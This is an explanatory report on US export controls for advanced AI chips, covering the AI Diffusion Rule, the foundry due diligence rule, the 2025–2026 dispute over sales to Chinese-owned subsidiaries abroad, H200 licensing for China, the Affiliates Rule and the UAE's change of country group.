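BIS left 20 A:5 countries off the list: Argentina, Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, India, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia, Switzerland and Türkiye. All 20 were also in A:1. BIS also left off seven A:6 countries: Albania, Cyprus, Israel, Malta, Mexico, Singapore and South Africa. Of these, Mexico and South Africa were also in A:1. Ten of the 27 members of the European Union made the list.

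BIS gave two criteria for the list. A country's government had to have measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and the country needed an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI in the common security interests of the United States and its partners. BIS did not explain how any particular country met or failed these criteria. The first is at least relevant to diversion, unlike the missile concerns behind D:4. The second is so vague that it is hard to tell why Spain qualified and Portugal did not.

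The European Commission objected on the day of the release, saying that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that all its members should be able to buy American chips without limits. Goods normally move freely within the EU's single market, but under the rule, a company sending an AI server from Berlin to Warsaw would have been reexporting it to a country outside the list.

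American companies objected as well. Nvidia said the rule would weaken the country's technological lead and would control hardware already common in gaming computers. In the gaming objection, Nvidia overlooked the wider ACA exception, which let exporters send gaming cards to most countries without notice. In February 2025 Microsoft asked President Donald Trump's new administration to remove the quantity limits for partners such as Poland and Switzerland, arguing that customers who could not count on American chips would turn to China. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that BIS had rushed out a major change just before a new president took office, without proper consultation. By mid-May, the docket of the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) showed 67 comments on the rule.

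### The exception for allied companies

Exporters could use a new license exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), to send .a items to the listed countries. The buyer had to be located in a listed country, and both the buyer and any ultimate parent had to be headquartered in listed countries. A German company in Munich qualified, as did an American company's subsidiary there, but a Polish company's subsidiary there did not.

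This was also a headquarters test. Under the 2023 test, only buyers headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country failed, but to use AIA, a buyer had to be headquartered in one of 19 countries, including the United States.

The buyer also had to sign a certificate with three main promises. It would not pass the chips to a company headquartered or located outside the listed countries, would not rent such a company enough computing power to train a model above the new threshold for model weights, and would not supply the chips to any end user, or for any end use, that the EAR prohibit. BIS could authorize exceptions to all three. The rental promise was a limited control on remote computing, almost two years before BIS imposed a license requirement for it.

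### Quantity limits for most other countries

Every destination that was neither a listed ally nor a D:5 country fell into a third category. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts this category at about 120 countries, but it included about 150 members of the United Nations. For .a items, BIS now applied the same limits to Poland, India, Singapore, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia. This closed the gap that had let exporters send A100s to a trading company in Malaysia without a license, but it also limited exports to Poland.

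BIS would review license applications for these countries under a presumption of approval until a country reached its limit, and under a policy of denial after that. It set the limit at 790 million TPP per country for 2025 through 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the same rough figure. The limit applied to the running total of chips licensed from the start of 2025, and BIS would subtract chips that buyers had lost, broken, moved or resold. Chips exported before 2025 did not count.

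Because BIS set the limit in TPP, a country could buy fewer chips as they got faster. Nvidia's B200, the successor to the H100 generation, performs about 2,250 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000. A country that bought only B200s would reach its limit after about 22,000 chips.

A government could have its country's limit doubled by giving the United States assurances about protecting the chips. Buyers could also get chips outside the national limit in two ways:

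| Limit | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer per year under License Exception LPP | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One country with government assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One National Validated End User in one country, first quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same company, fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
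| The same company, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP) covered small orders. The 3,000 A100s in the earlier examples total about 15 million TPP, so a Polish company could have received them without a license. It would have had to buy them directly from the exporter, because the exception did not cover sales through distributors. The Bureau of Industry and Security counted purchases by an ultimate parent and all its subsidiaries together, so a company could not increase its allowance by opening subsidiaries.

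For large projects, BIS divided its 2024 data center authorization into two programs. A National Validated End User could build up to a quarterly limit in each approved country if it met security conditions. BIS set these limits about a year, or one model generation, behind the cluster size it thought developers would need for the most advanced models. This program was open to companies from everywhere except Macau and D:5 countries.

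A Universal Validated End User had to be headquartered in a listed country and could build data centers in many countries under one authorization. It could put no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the listed countries and no more than 7 percent in any one unlisted country. Those based in the United States also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power there. A US cloud company with the equivalent of one million H100s could therefore put up to 70,000 in Poland, more than Poland's national limit.

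These alternatives weaken the objection that BIS was cutting partners off from AI. Most companies need far fewer than 1,700 H100s a year, and a large operator could apply for validated status. But the US government controlled the approvals, and one buyer's large project could use up a country's limit, leaving none for other buyers' licenses. A government planning a public AI data center had reason to worry about both.

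The regulation was unclear about whether the quantity limit applied to an American company seeking an ordinary license for its own data center in Warsaw. Under one paragraph, BIS would presumptively approve applications for companies headquartered in a listed country, with no quantity limit. Under the next, the limit applied to shipments to any unlisted country, such as Poland. In its explanation, BIS mentioned the limit only for buyers headquartered outside the listed countries, so the company would probably have been exempt.

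Another exception, Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM), protected supply chains by letting private companies outside Macau and D:5 receive chips to develop, make or store them. Neither the companies nor their ultimate parents could be headquartered in those places. The companies could not use the chips to train AI models, and the finished products had to go to customers outside Macau and D:5.

### How the headquarters test moved to section 742.6

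BIS also changed the legal basis for controlling sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Until then, the destination rule in § 742.6(a)(6)(iii) and the headquarters test in § 744.23(a)(3)(i) both applied to chips such as the A100.

In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS split § 742.6(a)(6)(iii) in two. The new paragraph (A) requires a license to send .a items "to or within any destination worldwide", and paragraph (B) keeps the 2023 formula for .b items. Because every foreign buyer now needed a license for .a items, a separate headquarters requirement for them was redundant. According to BIS's May 2026 guidance, the rule moved that requirement from § 744.23(a) into § 742.6 as part of the worldwide requirement. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirms that the .a items include the related .z products.

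| For .a items | 2023 headquarters test | After the January 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Provision | § 744.23(a)(3)(i) | § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) |
| Type of control | End-user control | Worldwide destination control |
| When a buyer outside the D groups needs a license | If the exporter knows of a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country | Always, unless an exception applies |
| What the buyer's headquarters decides | Whether the exporter needs a license | Which exceptions are available and how BIS reviews the application |

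Paragraph (A) does not mention headquarters. The wording about Macau and D:5 moved to the conditions of the license exceptions and to the review policy in § 742.6(b)(10)(iii)(A)(1), which sets a presumption of denial for these buyers.

Suppose a Shanghai company's subsidiary in Frankfurt ordered 3,000 A100s. The distributor needed a license under the 2023 test because of the parent company, and under the new paragraph because the chips were going to a foreign country. It could not use AIA or LPP because of the parent, and BIS would presumptively refuse the application. If the distributor knew who owned the buyer, the result was the same under both rules.

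The change mattered more if the distributor did not know that the buyer's real parent was in Shanghai. Under the 2023 test, a distributor deceived by convincing documents needed no license, but paragraph (A) required one whatever the distributor knew, and AIA did not cover such a buyer. Sellers therefore had a much stronger reason to check ownership.

The drawback was that the same sentence now set the requirement for Chinese subsidiaries and for every German and Polish company. When BIS later stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, companies questioned whether the older control on Chinese subsidiaries still applied.

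### The foundry due diligence rule

A second rule, effective January 16, 2025, dealt with chips still at the factory. A foundry such as TSMC makes chips to other companies' designs and may not know how powerful a finished chip will be. If a front company for a Chinese firm described an AI chip as an ordinary processor, the foundry might ship it without a license.

The existing red flag for designs with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory had not solved this problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the 3A090 limits. A customer could order silicon dies just below the threshold and have another company package them into a more powerful product. Some contracts also barred foundries from examining a customer's design files. BIS said the risk was "not hypothetical" and described persistent attempts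 to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

BIS responded by requiring foundries to presume that a logic chip is a 3A090.a data center chip if it is made with a "16/14 nanometer" or more advanced process, or with non-planar transistors. Logic chips like these are used in phones, cars and cameras as well as AI data centers. The presumption also applies to outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs), which package chips and check that they work, but not to later sellers.

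A foundry or OSAT can overcome the presumption in any of three ways:

- An "approved" or "authorized" designer states the chip's TPP and performance density, for instance in a data sheet, and the figures show that the chip is not in 3A090.a.
- The foundry packages the chip itself outside Macau and the D:5 countries and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An OSAT on BIS's approved list packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

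For chips without high-bandwidth memory, BIS raised the transistor limit to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion for exports from 2029. The text gives no higher figure for 2028, apparently by mistake. A foundry estimates each die's transistor count from its area, as it does for the red flag, and adds the counts together.

BIS named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, MediaTek and Sony, and 24 approved OSATs. A designer not on the list could count as authorized if it met three conditions. Its headquarters had to be in Taiwan or in an A:1 or A:5 country. It could not be located in Macau or a D:5 country, or have an ultimate parent headquartered in one of those places. It also had to give the foundry information about itself, which the foundry would report to BIS every quarter.

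This is the main use of A:1 in the AI chip controls. Also naming A:5 added no countries in January 2025, because all of its members were already in A:1. Taiwan had to be named separately because it does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement. Designers in Israel and Singapore, which are in A:6 but not A:1, could not become authorized, but they could apply for approved status or rely on a transistor count.

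BIS reasoned that these countries belong to export control regimes, have the authority to control important items, or otherwise have an incentive to ensure companies comply. It also noted that they account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue, so most orders could continue without a license. Still, a country's membership in A:1 is only indirect evidence that a particular designer there is honest about its chip.

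### One designer's chip

Suppose a small company in Warsaw designs a camera chip for factory robots and orders it from TSMC. The chip performs 100 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 800, far below the 3A090.a limits. It has an area of 150 square millimeters, and the manufacturing process fits about 100 million transistors into each square millimeter, for a total of about 15 billion.

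TSMC would make the camera chip with a process more advanced than 16 nanometers, so it would have to presume that the chip is a controlled AI chip. If TSMC could not overcome that presumption, it would need to treat the chip like an A100 when shipping it to Poland.

The company is not on BIS's approved list, but Poland is in A:1 and the company has no Chinese parent. It agrees to provide its address, a contact and the other required information, and TSMC fills in a vetting form. Its questions include whether the company lacks a website, whether it is overpaying, and whether any firm in its corporate hierarchy has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. The last question is broader than the headquarters test, which covers only the company and its ultimate parent. TSMC must investigate any "yes" before going ahead. If it finds no problem, the company's data sheet is enough to overcome the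 presumption, and TSMC can ship the chip without a license under the AI chip controls.

If the designer were in Singapore instead, TSMC could not rely on the designer's data sheet. TSMC could still package the chip in Taiwan and attest that it has 15 billion transistors. But if TSMC sent the unpackaged dies to an OSAT that BIS had not approved, it could not overcome the presumption.

As BIS wrote the rule, the Warsaw company's headquarters in Poland would give it only temporary authorized status after April 13, 2026. The company would have to apply for approved status, and it would remain authorized for only 180 days after applying. If it applied on May 1, 2026, BIS would have until October 28 to approve it before it lost its authorized status.

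A country's standing under the two rules depended on the transaction. Poland was in A:1, so BIS would accept a Warsaw company's own statement about a chip it had designed. But Poland was not among the 18 allies, so if the same company wanted to buy 5,000 H100s for its own data center, BIS would count them against Poland's national limit.

The two rules were also linked, because exporters could use AIA and ACM for chips that a foundry shipped under 3A090.a only if the chips' designer was approved or authorized. BIS expected the foundry rule to produce 375 more license applications a year and about 1,700 other submissions.

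### Enforcement called off

On May 13, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and said it would issue a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The national limits never took effect in practice, but the text remained in the regulations. In August 2026, eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* still contained the exception for the 18 allies. BIS did not narrow the presumption in the foundry rule, a separate regulation, until November 2026.

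## May 2025 to May 2026: an unenforced rule and a dispute over Chinese subsidiaries abroad

BIS announced the end of enforcement in a press release and did not amend the regulations until November 2026. For a year, companies had to work out from the announcement which license requirements for AI chips still applied. The hardest case was a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country outside the D groups, such as Malaysia.

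### The argument that a gap had opened

Suppose that in June 2025 a Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Malaysia ordered servers with 3,000 H100s from a manufacturer in Taiwan. Whether the manufacturer needed a license depended on three earlier decisions:

1. In November 2023, BIS required a license for such a sale because of the buyer's parent, under the headquarters test in § 744.23.
2. In January 2025, BIS took the most powerful chips out of that test, because the AI Diffusion Rule now required a license for them everywhere, under § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A).
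3. In May 2025, BIS said that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

So the only one of these provisions that still required a license for the sale was one that BIS had promised not to enforce. That provision's wording does not distinguish the Chinese subsidiary from a Malaysian bank, so if the bank could buy H100s freely, a seller might conclude that the subsidiary could too.

Under this reading, the manufacturer could have sent the subsidiary Nvidia H100s without notifying BIS. It would still have had to notify BIS before sending A30s, because BIS had left the less powerful 3A090.b chips in § 744.23. BIS is very unlikely to have intended this, but that does not settle what the regulations required.

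The argument also cannot apply to the whole paragraph. In January 2025 BIS had moved the destination rule for the most powerful chips into it, so if BIS had stopped enforcing all of it, exporters could have sent H100s straight to Shanghai. *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips*, a June 2026 Bloomberg article by Hawkins, reports that people widely understood that BIS would keep enforcing the restrictions on the 45 destinations covered since 2023. BIS had not said whether it would also keep enforcing them against any buyers elsewhere. The dispute was therefore about how much of the paragraph BIS was still enforcing.

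| Order placed in June 2025 | License requirement enforced, if there was a gap | License requirement enforced, according to BIS |
|---|---|---|
| H100s for any buyer in Shanghai | Yes | Yes |
| H100s for a Malaysian bank in Malaysia | No | No |
| H100s for a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | No | Yes |
| A30s for the same subsidiary | Yes, unless the seller uses NAC | Yes, unless the seller uses NAC |

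Any gap did not cover Nvidia's direct sales. An Nvidia official told Freifeld and Potkin of Reuters that the Commerce Department had sent the company a letter imposing a license requirement. Hawkins reports that AMD was under similar controls. But both companies sell many of their chips to manufacturers that build them into servers, and the dispute was about what those manufacturers could do.

### BIS's answer of May 31, 2026

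"The floodgates have quietly opened", an anonymous paper dated May 29, 2026, set out the argument and circulated quickly in Washington. On Sunday, May 31, BIS posted guidance on its website. It said it had recently been asked whether it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement for the most powerful chips, and said that it was.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reasoned that the May 2025 announcement had not affected the requirement, because the requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS was still enforcing § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) for chips meant for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, but not for other chips. This in effect divided one license requirement in two, using a distinction that the regulatory paragraph itself does not make.

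A rule that BIS published in January 2026, before the dispute became public, partly supports the agency's account. It kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned buyers outside China, which suggests that BIS thought those buyers needed licenses. But nobody doubted that these buyers needed licenses in Saudi Arabia or Vietnam, where the requirement already applied, so the presumption would have had a purpose even if they did not need licenses in Malaysia.

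The claim that the requirement simply continued from 2023 is less convincing, because § 742.6 lacks the "knowledge" condition of the 2023 test. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports of advanced computing* that BIS could therefore pursue violations on a strict liability basis, even against a seller that did not know who owned the buyer.

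It is also hard to argue that unlicensed sales were clearly legal. An agency does not repeal a regulation by announcing that it will not enforce it, and the worldwide requirement stayed in the text. A company facing a penalty could still argue that BIS had not given it fair warning, since the agency had publicly disavowed the rule and did not say until a year later that part of it still applied.

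### Disagreement among officials and the evidence of sales

Trump administration officials disagreed about what their policy had been. Hawkins reports that at least some believed the May 2025 decisions had made sales to Chinese subsidiaries legal until BIS posted the guidance. An unnamed BIS official said that the loophole had never existed and that anyone who had shipped chips to these buyers without a license had violated the controls.

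The anonymous paper also claimed that in spring 2026 BIS had sent a company a "written advisory opinion" confirming that the company needed no license for such sales. The paper gave no evidence, and the BIS official called the claim false. When Bloomberg asked whether BIS had confirmed the loophole in any other written communication, the official said the agency was reviewing its records.

Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of a House panel on China, praised BIS for closing a loophole. Democratic Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim said the administration might have accidentally let the most advanced American chips reach Chinese companies. China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of abusing export controls. But Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, found that trade lawyers and people in the industry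 expected the guidance to have a limited effect because they saw it as more of a clarification than a new restriction.

The evidence that companies used the gap is weak. One unnamed chip industry source, whom Freifeld and Potkin describe as having deep knowledge of the supply chain, estimated that exporters had sent hundreds of thousands of chips to these buyers. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, wrote that Chinese companies had "very likely" been buying them "at scale". Neither report identifies a seller, a buyer or a shipment. Hawkins wrote a few days later that it was unclear whether any such sales had occurred.

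However, some evidence suggests that companies followed BIS's reading of the rule. Nvidia said that its partners had always acted as though there was no loophole, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. Some companies had also continued to apply for licenses, for example to ship Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia. Given the presumption of denial, a server maker that thought it could legally ship without a license had little reason to apply, so these applications show that some companies followed BIS's reading, but not how many did.

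### Data centers that already had the chips

BIS allows "bona fide" data center operators that otherwise comply with the EAR to continue using, storing, servicing and disposing of their chips "until further notice".

Without this allowance, the guidance could have caused trouble for companies that had no part in the original sale. General Prohibition Ten of the EAR bars companies from knowingly dealing in illegally exported items, which includes using or servicing them. If a manufacturer had sent H100s to the subsidiary in Malaysia without a license, a local technician who knew about the sale could have broken the rules by repairing a server containing them. Hogan Lovells reads the allowance as suggesting that such work would not be a violation.

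The allowance lets a Chinese company that obtained chips during the disputed year keep using them for now, but it does not excuse the seller or permit the subsidiary to buy more. BIS did not define "bona fide" or say how many data centers it had in mind.

### The foundry rule

McGuire and the anonymous paper also described a gap at the chip factories that the guidance did not address. Under the foundry due diligence rule of January 2025, TSMC has to presume that many advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless it can show otherwise. But the presumption only classifies the chip, so it stops a shipment only if a chip with that classification needs a license for the destination and buyer.

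Suppose a small company in Singapore that secretly works for a Chinese firm orders chips from TSMC. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, TSMC needed a license or an exception to ship the chips to Singapore if it could not overcome the presumption. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, TSMC could classify the same chips as 3A090.a and ship them to a buyer that appeared to be Singaporean. Saif Khan, who worked on both rules in the Biden administration, told Bloomberg that BIS had arguably nullified the foundry rule in this way without rescinding it.

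The BIS official also denied that this gap existed and said BIS was considering separate guidance on it. On BIS's strict reading of § 742.6, TSMC would still need a license if the Singapore company's ultimate parent was in China. But if the company was only a front for a customer and had no Chinese parent, the headquarters test would not clearly cover it. The Trump administration had twice drafted rules that would have made both problems obsolete, according to Hawkins, but had issued neither by June 2026.

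### January 2026: case-by-case review for some chips going to China

During the same year, BIS made it easier to sell some powerful chips to China itself. In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. Bloomberg's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) explains that the administration wanted American chips to compete in China with those of Huawei and other Chinese companies. On January 15, 2026, BIS replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review.

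To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it must have been commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule. DRAM bandwidth is how fast the processor can exchange data with its memory, which often limits how quickly a chip can run a large AI model.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Approximate memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within both limits |
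|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 5,000 | 2,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to end users located in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments from other countries, so an H200 made at TSMC's factory in Taiwan has to go to the United States before it goes to Shanghai.

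BIS also kept that presumption for Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. A cloud company in Hangzhou could therefore have a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in China than for one in Malaysia, even though the US government could inspect the chips more easily in Malaysia. BIS did not explain why it treated the two cases differently.

### The conditions

To qualify for case-by-case review, the applicant has to certify that it meets a list of conditions and supply supporting information:

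- **Supply:** Exports must not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from chips for them. The total computing power of the product sent to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to customers in the United States.
- **Military users:** The chips must not be for military or weapons uses, or for companies on the Entity List. These users may not have remote access to the chips either.
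- **Customer screening:** The Chinese buyer must have procedures for checking who uses its computers, and the applicant must describe them to BIS. The applicant must also describe the data center's physical security.
- **Rented computing:** If the buyer rents out the chips, it may not pass on model weights trained on them to users that the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.
- **Testing:** An independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chips' performance before they leave the country.

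The supply condition prevents a company from designing a chip only for China. If Nvidia has shipped 400,000 units of a chip to American customers, it can export up to 200,000 to China and Macau, and if it has shipped none, it can export none. The A800, which Nvidia created for China in 2022, would have been hard to sell there under this rule.

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale. It can test a sample from each shipment instead of every chip. BIS can withdraw its approval of a laboratory at any time. The test confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the application states, but BIS has to rely on the buyer's own screening to determine how they will be used.

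Meeting all the conditions entitles an applicant to a review but does not guarantee a license. BIS expected only about 100 more applications a year, but lawmakers were still worried about the rule. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reports that Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said at a hearing that China would likely overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell its chips there freely.

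### Eight places instead of D:5

The applicant must also give BIS a list of intended remote users in eight places, including users elsewhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in one of them. Here BIS named the places and did not refer to D:5. A comparison with D:5 as it stood on January 15, 2026 shows how much this narrowed the list:

| Status | Places |
|---|---|
| Named in the rule and in D:5 | Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Venezuela |
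| Named in the rule but not in D:5 | Macau |
| In D:5 but not named in the rule | Afghanistan, Burma, Central African Republic, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Haiti, Iraq, Lebanon, Libya, Nicaragua, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Syria, Zimbabwe |

Suppose a Shanghai cloud company plans to rent H200s to customers in Beijing, Minsk and Harare. The applicant has to list the customers in Beijing and Minsk but not the one in Harare, unless that customer has a parent in one of the eight places. But if the customer in Harare wanted to buy the chips, BIS would review the application under a presumption of denial, because Zimbabwe is in D:5.

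BIS gave no reason for choosing these eight places. Few companies in the countries it left out are likely to rent thousands of AI chips, so BIS may lose little useful information by using the shorter list. Unlike the headquarters test, the list also stays the same when the State Department adds a country to its embargo list or removes one.

China's inclusion matters most because a Chinese data center's customers are probably mostly in China. A company planning to use the chips for its own research can easily list the users. A cloud provider with thousands of changing customers would find this much harder, especially because it has to identify them before it gets the chips.

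### What happened to the sales

BIS approved far more chips than once seemed likely. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced the release of licensing records on November 19, 2026. They show that by May 11 BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs for companies with Chinese ties, across 21 applications. That was about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million chips Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell.

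If all the approved chips were H200s, their combined TPP would be about 13.9 billion, more than 17 times the limit the AI Diffusion Rule would have set for Poland over three years.

The Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reports that in March officials had discussed a cap of 75,000 for each Chinese company. Alibaba's figure matches that cap, but Tencent's is twice as high, so BIS either did not adopt the cap or did not count Tencent's subsidiaries together.

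The Defense Department has identified all four companies as having ties to China's military. BIS's conditions exclude military users as the EAR define them, and BIS evidently did not consider the Defense Department's finding enough to disqualify a buyer.

The released records do not show how many chips reached China. Their entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Nvidia said in November 2026 that it had made "limited shipments" under its licenses but had stopped, although it still held approvals. It did not say how many chips it had shipped. Chinese demand was also uncertain from the start. In December 2025 the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, citing news reports, said China was rejecting the H200 in favor of its own chips.

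### The Affiliates Rule

The headquarters test applies to a limited set of products and mostly to Chinese buyers. On September 29, 2025, BIS introduced a broader ownership test, the Affiliates Rule, for companies on the Entity List and certain other lists. The rule extended the restrictions on a listed company to any foreign firm in which that company held at least 50 percent, directly or through other firms. If several listed companies held shares in the same firm, exporters had to add their stakes together.

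One ownership chart shows how the two tests differ. A Shanghai company that is not on the Entity List owns a data center company in Singapore and a chip designer in Shenzhen. The chip designer is on the Entity List and holds shares in three firms abroad.

| Foreign firm and its owners | Headquarters test, for A100s | Affiliates Rule, when in force |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore data center company: Shanghai company 100% | Applies | Does not apply, because the Shanghai company is not listed |
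| Malaysian server company: chip designer 60%, local investors 40% | Applies, because the ultimate parent is in Shanghai | Applies |
| German research venture: chip designer 50%, German carmaker 50% | Unclear, because BIS has not defined "ultimate parent" | Applies |
| Singapore software company: chip designer 30%, its Singaporean founders 70% | Does not apply | Does not apply, because the stake is below 50% |

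To apply the headquarters test, an exporter traces ownership up to the company at the top of the chain. The Affiliates Rule requires more information, because the exporter must find listed companies anywhere in the chain and work out how much they own, which may depend on the exact size of several shareholdings. However, the rule's 50 percent threshold gives a clear answer for the German venture, while the headquarters test does not.

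The headquarters test covers only advanced computing items, while an Entity List entry often covers everything subject to the EAR. Under the Affiliates Rule, a supplier could therefore have needed a license to send the Malaysian server company ordinary American office computers.

Companies would try to avoid the two tests in different ways. A new holding company in Singapore might avoid the headquarters test, but the Affiliates Rule would still apply because the chip designer would still own 60 percent of the Malaysian firm. The designer could avoid the Affiliates Rule by selling shares until it held 49 percent. If it kept control of the firm, the headquarters test might still apply, depending on what "ultimate parent" means.

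The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for one year from November 10, 2025. Shortly before that year ended, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension until January 10, 2027. BIS gave no reason in the extension, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links it to the trade truce between the United States and China. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organizations for two months from November 10, 2026.

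For AI chips, the suspension makes little difference to most Chinese-owned firms abroad, because the headquarters test covers them anyway. It matters more for other goods, and for firms that belong to listed companies outside Macau and the D:5 countries. BIS has said it will consider public comments on the Affiliates Rule in future rulemaking, so the rule could change before exporters have to follow it again.

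## July 2026: the United Arab Emirates changes group but its chip controls stay

On July 10, 2026, BIS removed the United Arab Emirates (UAE) from D:3 and D:4 and added it to A:5, the group for close partners. Under the 2023 formula, either leaving D:4 or joining A:5 would have ended the license requirement for AI chip exports to the country. BIS kept the requirement by naming the UAE separately, but exempted the Emirati government, two Emirati AI companies and eight American technology companies.

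### Leaving D:3 and D:4

The UAE was already in Group B, so exporters could use exceptions such as LVS and GBS there. But its place in D:3 and D:4 closed or limited seven other license exceptions, which Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, list one by one. BIS described the old limits in the Federal Register:

| License exception | What it covers | Limit before July 10, 2026 |
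|---|---|---|
| TMP | Temporary exports and goods in transit | Closed to display goods and goods in transit through the United States, if they had missile, chemical or biological controls |
| GOV, APR | Shipments for governments, certain reexports | Generally closed to missile technology items |
| TSU, AVS | Certain technology and software, aircraft and vessels | Restricted for missile technology items |
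| ACE, BAG | Cybersecurity tools, travelers' baggage | Some provisions unavailable |

The change of group did not alter the UAE's row in the Commerce Country Chart, so a drone controlled for missile technology reasons still needs a license for the UAE unless the exporter can use an exception. BIS expected the wider choice of exceptions to reduce license applications by only about 50 a year.

The UAE's removal from D:4 also ended some end-use controls. Before July 10, an American company needed a license to sell even EAR99 electric motors to an Emirati firm if it knew they would go into a drone that could fly at least 300 kilometers. An American engineer who helped build such a drone could also need a license. Neither restriction now applies in the UAE, although controls on missiles meant to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons apply everywhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's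 *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) presents support for the country's drone programs as one of the main results.

### Joining A:5 without full access to STA

Exporters can use License Exception STA for a wide range of buyers in other A:5 countries. For shipments to the UAE, they can use it only if the "ultimate consignee" (the final recipient of the shipment) and every end user are on a new list in Supplement No. 8 to Part 740, and the list specifies that BIS has approved them for STA. The purchaser and any middlemen do not have to be on the list.

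BIS gives thermal imaging cameras for data center security as an example of what exporters can now send under STA. An exporter can use the exception to supply Microsoft's subsidiary in Abu Dhabi, even if a trading company in Dubai places the order, but not to supply a nearby hotel, because the hotel is not on the list.

BIS did not say directly why it limited STA in this way. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs suggests in *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* that BIS vets individual recipients instead of trusting the state because the UAE belongs to none of the four export control regimes. Senator Elizabeth Warren noted in a letter of August 5 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) that every other A:5 country belongs to at least one of these regimes.

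Membership in A:5 can also matter outside Part 740. Under the foundry rule, a chip designer headquartered in an A:5 country could become "authorized", which let TSMC rely on the designer's own data sheet. Under that wording, designers in Abu Dhabi became eligible in July 2026 if they also applied for approved status. BIS did not discuss this effect.

The change also affects notifications to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. Some investors must notify the committee before buying into a company with sensitive technology, but an investor eligible for STA may not have to. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), the UAE government might benefit from this, but the two Emirati AI companies would not, because BIS did not approve them for STA.

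### How BIS kept the chip license requirement

The UAE was never in D:1 or D:5 during this period, so whether the 2023 formula covered it depended on D:4 and A:5:

| The UAE's position | Does the 2023 formula cover it? |
|---|---|
| In D:4 but not A:5, as before July 10 | Yes |
| In both D:4 and A:5 | No, because the formula excludes A:5 countries |
| In neither D:4 nor A:5 | No |
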